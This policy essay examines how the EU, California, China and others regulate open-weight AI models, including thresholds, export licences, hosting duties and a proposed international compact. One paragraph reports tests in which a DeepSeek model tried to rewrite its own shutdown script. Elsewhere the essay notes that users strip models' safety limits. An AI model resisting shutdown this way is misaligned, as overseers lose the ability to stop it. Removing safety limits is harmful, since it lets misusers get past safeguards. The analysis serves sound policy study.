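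The European Union's AI Act does cover open models. It excuses the developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, but not if a model poses a "systemic risk", which means roughly that its abilities could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, and the European Commission can add others. The developer must then:

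- test the model, including by attacking it;
- assess the risks and reduce them;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer runs its own tests, and no official has to approve the model before release.

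The Act contains much less about people who later remove a model's safety limits. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, which is far more than a hobbyist uses by running Heretic for ten minutes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the same rules to open and closed models. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 makes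 it harder for a large company to leave out safeguards quietly, but it still allows a company to release a dangerous model if it reports the danger openly.

Both laws base their thresholds on the amount of computing because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. But distillation and better training methods can produce the same dangerous ability with less computing, so some capable models will fall below the threshold.

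Some developers are writing their own rules. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for a model's hosted service and its open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the policy can restrict the release of weights.

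Separate approvals make sense because a provider's filters don't come with the weights. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on, and in 40% with them off. The policy is still only a voluntary commitment that DeepSeek can withdraw. Comparing each model with the best one already available also lets risk build up in small steps.

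### The decision to publish

A government could require a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model. This is the last point at which a rule can prevent the model from becoming available to everyone. The United States has just moved away from such controls, as the November chip rule also repealed an export control on model weights. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, had introduced that control in its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The control covered only certain closed models, and the Trump administration had said within months that it wouldn't enforce it.

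An American licence would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts have treated computer code as speech, partly because one programmer can learn an idea by reading another's code, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

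If American developers alone needed a licence, users could turn to foreign models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would lead governments, universities and startups elsewhere to build on Chinese models.

China has proposed its own export licence. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), announced on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export restrictions and bans. The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The draft excludes anything already public. Comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

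The draft is very lenient towards open release. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that developers who publish AI technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. Foreigners who use a Chinese model over the internet wouldn't count as receiving an export. By contrast, in June the American government treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

A few items are stricter. Technology for generating malicious code with AI would go on the banned list, and technology for finding software flaws with AI would go on the restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Most capable models can write some malicious code, so the effect of the malicious-code ban depends on whether officials apply it to general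 models or only to specialised tools. Applying it broadly could stop releases such as GLM-5.3, but the promise of automatic licences suggests that officials don't intend to do so.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people get published models from a site such as Hugging Face. The company's content policy forbids illegal material, malware and sexual content involving children, among other things. Its staff can ask an uploader to change a model, limit who can download it, or remove it. In practice they seem to judge a model more by its purpose than by whether it refuses requests. The site hosts many models stripped of their safety limits, and their labels would make them easy to find if Hugging Face wanted to remove them all.

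European law doesn't require hosting sites to search for models whose refusals have been removed. Under the Digital Services Act, a site must let people report illegal content, and may become liable if it knows about the content and doesn't act. But a model that answers every question isn't necessarily illegal, so the site may not have to act on a complaint about one.

MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail a mandatory safety review. He argues that a ban can work even though copies spread within minutes. Most people would still need a hosting site to download a model or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and American law applies to both. A ban would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users wouldn't want to look for it.

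This argument is convincing about casual users, but a hosting rule needs to cover all the popular sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image generators, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. An American ban could cover both sites, but not ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba in China, or people who share files directly with one another.

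Cloud companies may be a better place to enforce limits on the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run one. The American government already expects some checks on customers. Under conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company that wants a licence to export certain advanced chips must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised users. A similar rule could require cloud companies to watch for customers who use a large model to attack computers, though it would not affect a small model run on a laptop. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls, but it also describes companies that provide access to models as often the best placed to act.

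Some proposals would regulate models by where they come from rather than by what they can do. Lawfare mentions a push to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That rule would not cover an American model whose safety limits had been removed.

### Businesses that use Chinese models

The Trump administration is considering a milder rule for businesses. On 20 November Reuters reported that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites when they use Chinese AI models. The aim is to discourage the use of these models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

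It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that it mostly used American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Chinese models are popular because they are cheap and good enough. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. A US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

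Some companies would probably move to American open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron or Reflection AI's Beam. Others might argue about which models count as Chinese. Composer 2, the model in the programming tool Cursor, was built on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. A disclosure rule would have to specify how much retraining makes a model American.

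Disclosure could help customers who worry about hidden flaws or about depending on a Chinese supplier, but it does almost nothing to reduce misuse. Ransomware gangs won't comply, and businesses that would, such as a travel company with a customer service agent, are not the users people worry about when they worry about unrestricted models.

### People who misuse a model

Fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses. Criminal law therefore applies to everyone, including someone who removes a model's safety limits at home and then uses it to attack a hospital. But the police have to find that person without a provider's records, and he may live in a country that won't extradite him.

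Victims could instead sue the developer. California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking in the summer, according to a headline on Johnson's news site. However, OpenAI ran those agents itself. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent for holding a company negligent because it published an open-weight model that a stranger used in a large attack. If courts allowed such claims, an American developer might test more carefully or stop publishing, but a foreign developer with no property in the United States could ignore the judgment.

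Since punishment is so uncertain, some governments are also making rules for potential victims. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that seemed to have involved AI, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, promised to pass the bill. Better security helps against every attacker, including those using models that no rule could have stopped. But it is slow and expensive, and it protects an electricity company better than it protects a pensioner who gets a convincing call from someone pretending to be her grandson.

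### Developers in other countries

Nearly all of these rules are hardest to apply to a foreign developer that publishes its weights. For example, a company in Hangzhou with no office abroad could train a model on Chinese chips and put the weights on a Chinese site. The American chip rule wouldn't affect it, SB 53 probably couldn't be enforced against it, and a ban on American hosting sites would only make its model less convenient to download.

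The EU at least claims authority over such a company. Its AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a foreign developer whose open model poses a systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But a developer can try to use its licence to keep a model off the EU market. Tencent has published models under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. Such a licence keeps law-abiding companies in those places from using the model but doesn't prevent criminals there from downloading it.

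MacCarthy wants the United States to require safety tests before any model is sold or offered there. This would matter to a Chinese developer that earns money from American customers, but less to one that gives its model away to get attention. The threat of exclusion from the American market is also weaker if American businesses dislike it, and many now rely on Chinese models.

The Chinese government is in a much stronger position. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through the law or otherwise, so he infers that officials didn't consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doesn't expect fear of dissidents to change their minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to change them. In August,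 he thought Beijing hadn't decided how to balance openness and security. The October draft suggests that Beijing still favours openness, but it would create a licence that officials could later make harder to get.

That makes an agreement with China more valuable than another rule for American companies. MacCarthy thinks a narrow, technical agreement is possible, and points out that China and the United States already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks.

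### What an agreement would need

The governments would first have to agree on which models to cover, because their present thresholds don't match. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each weight the model uses to process that token.

Model A has 2.5 trillion weights but, like many recent designs, uses only 50 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations. Model B has 400 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 calculations.

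| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: more than 10^25 calculations | Below | Above |
| California: more than 10^26 calculations | Below | Below |
| China's draft: more than 2 trillion weights | Above | Below |

Neither measure shows whether a model can help somebody make a virus. An agreement could use size to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones a developer may publish. It would also need a way to cover small models that turn out to be unusually dangerous.

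Next, the countries would need shared tests. For open-weight models, these would have to use copies with their refusals removed. The British and American institutes have already assessed Kimi K3 together, so governments can cooperate on this. Cooperation with China would be more delicate, because a detailed test for help with biological weapons contains dangerous knowledge, and a detailed hacking test may reveal what a country can do. Each side could perhaps run its own tests and share only the method and the result.

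Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Each country would want to check that the others were keeping the agreement. Checking is easier for open-weight models than for closed ones. A tester can record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file of weights, and anyone can later check that the published file has the same code. If a developer skipped the tests, other countries would find out as soon as it published the model. By then the model would be public, so the agreement would also need a penalty large enough to deter the developer or its government.

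Secret models are much harder to check, because inspectors would have to know where the large clusters of chips are and roughly what they are used for. Neither the United States nor China is likely to allow that soon. An agreement on publication alone would still be worth having, because it would cover the models that criminals can download, though not those that armies keep secret.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

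The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
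- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

The second and third guardrails would suit open-weight models quite well, since a developer can report its tests and give outside experts access before publishing a model. The other two are much harder to reconcile with open release, because the developer can't step in when a downloaded model goes wrong or choose who uses it. If the G20 took these guardrails literally, its members would have to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. The list doesn't mention open weights, so each government could interpret it as it liked.

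It has no threshold or penalty yet either. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those could supply the shared tests. G20 agreements generally aren't legally binding, so governments would still have to pass their own laws. Britain intends to seek the international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

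The table below compares the rules, existing and proposed, with the four ways in which limits go missing.

| Rule | Developer never adds limits | User removes limits | Developer switches limits off | Stolen or resold access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Delay developers who need American chips | Almost no effect | No effect | Make a stolen large model harder to run |
| Action against distillation | Slows developers who copy closed models | No effect | No effect | Closes some resellers' accounts |
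| Tests before release | Work if the law covers the developer | Help if testers remove the refusals first | Help if they cover internal use | Help if they include checks on security |
| Licence to publish | Works where the government enforces it | Keeps the riskiest weights private | No effect | No effect |
| Duties for hosting sites and clouds | Make the model harder to find or run | Stop casual users | No effect | Little effect |
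| Disclosure by businesses | Little effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Criminal law and liability | After harm, if the developer is within reach | After harm, if police find the user | After harm, against a known company | After harm, if police find the thief or reseller |
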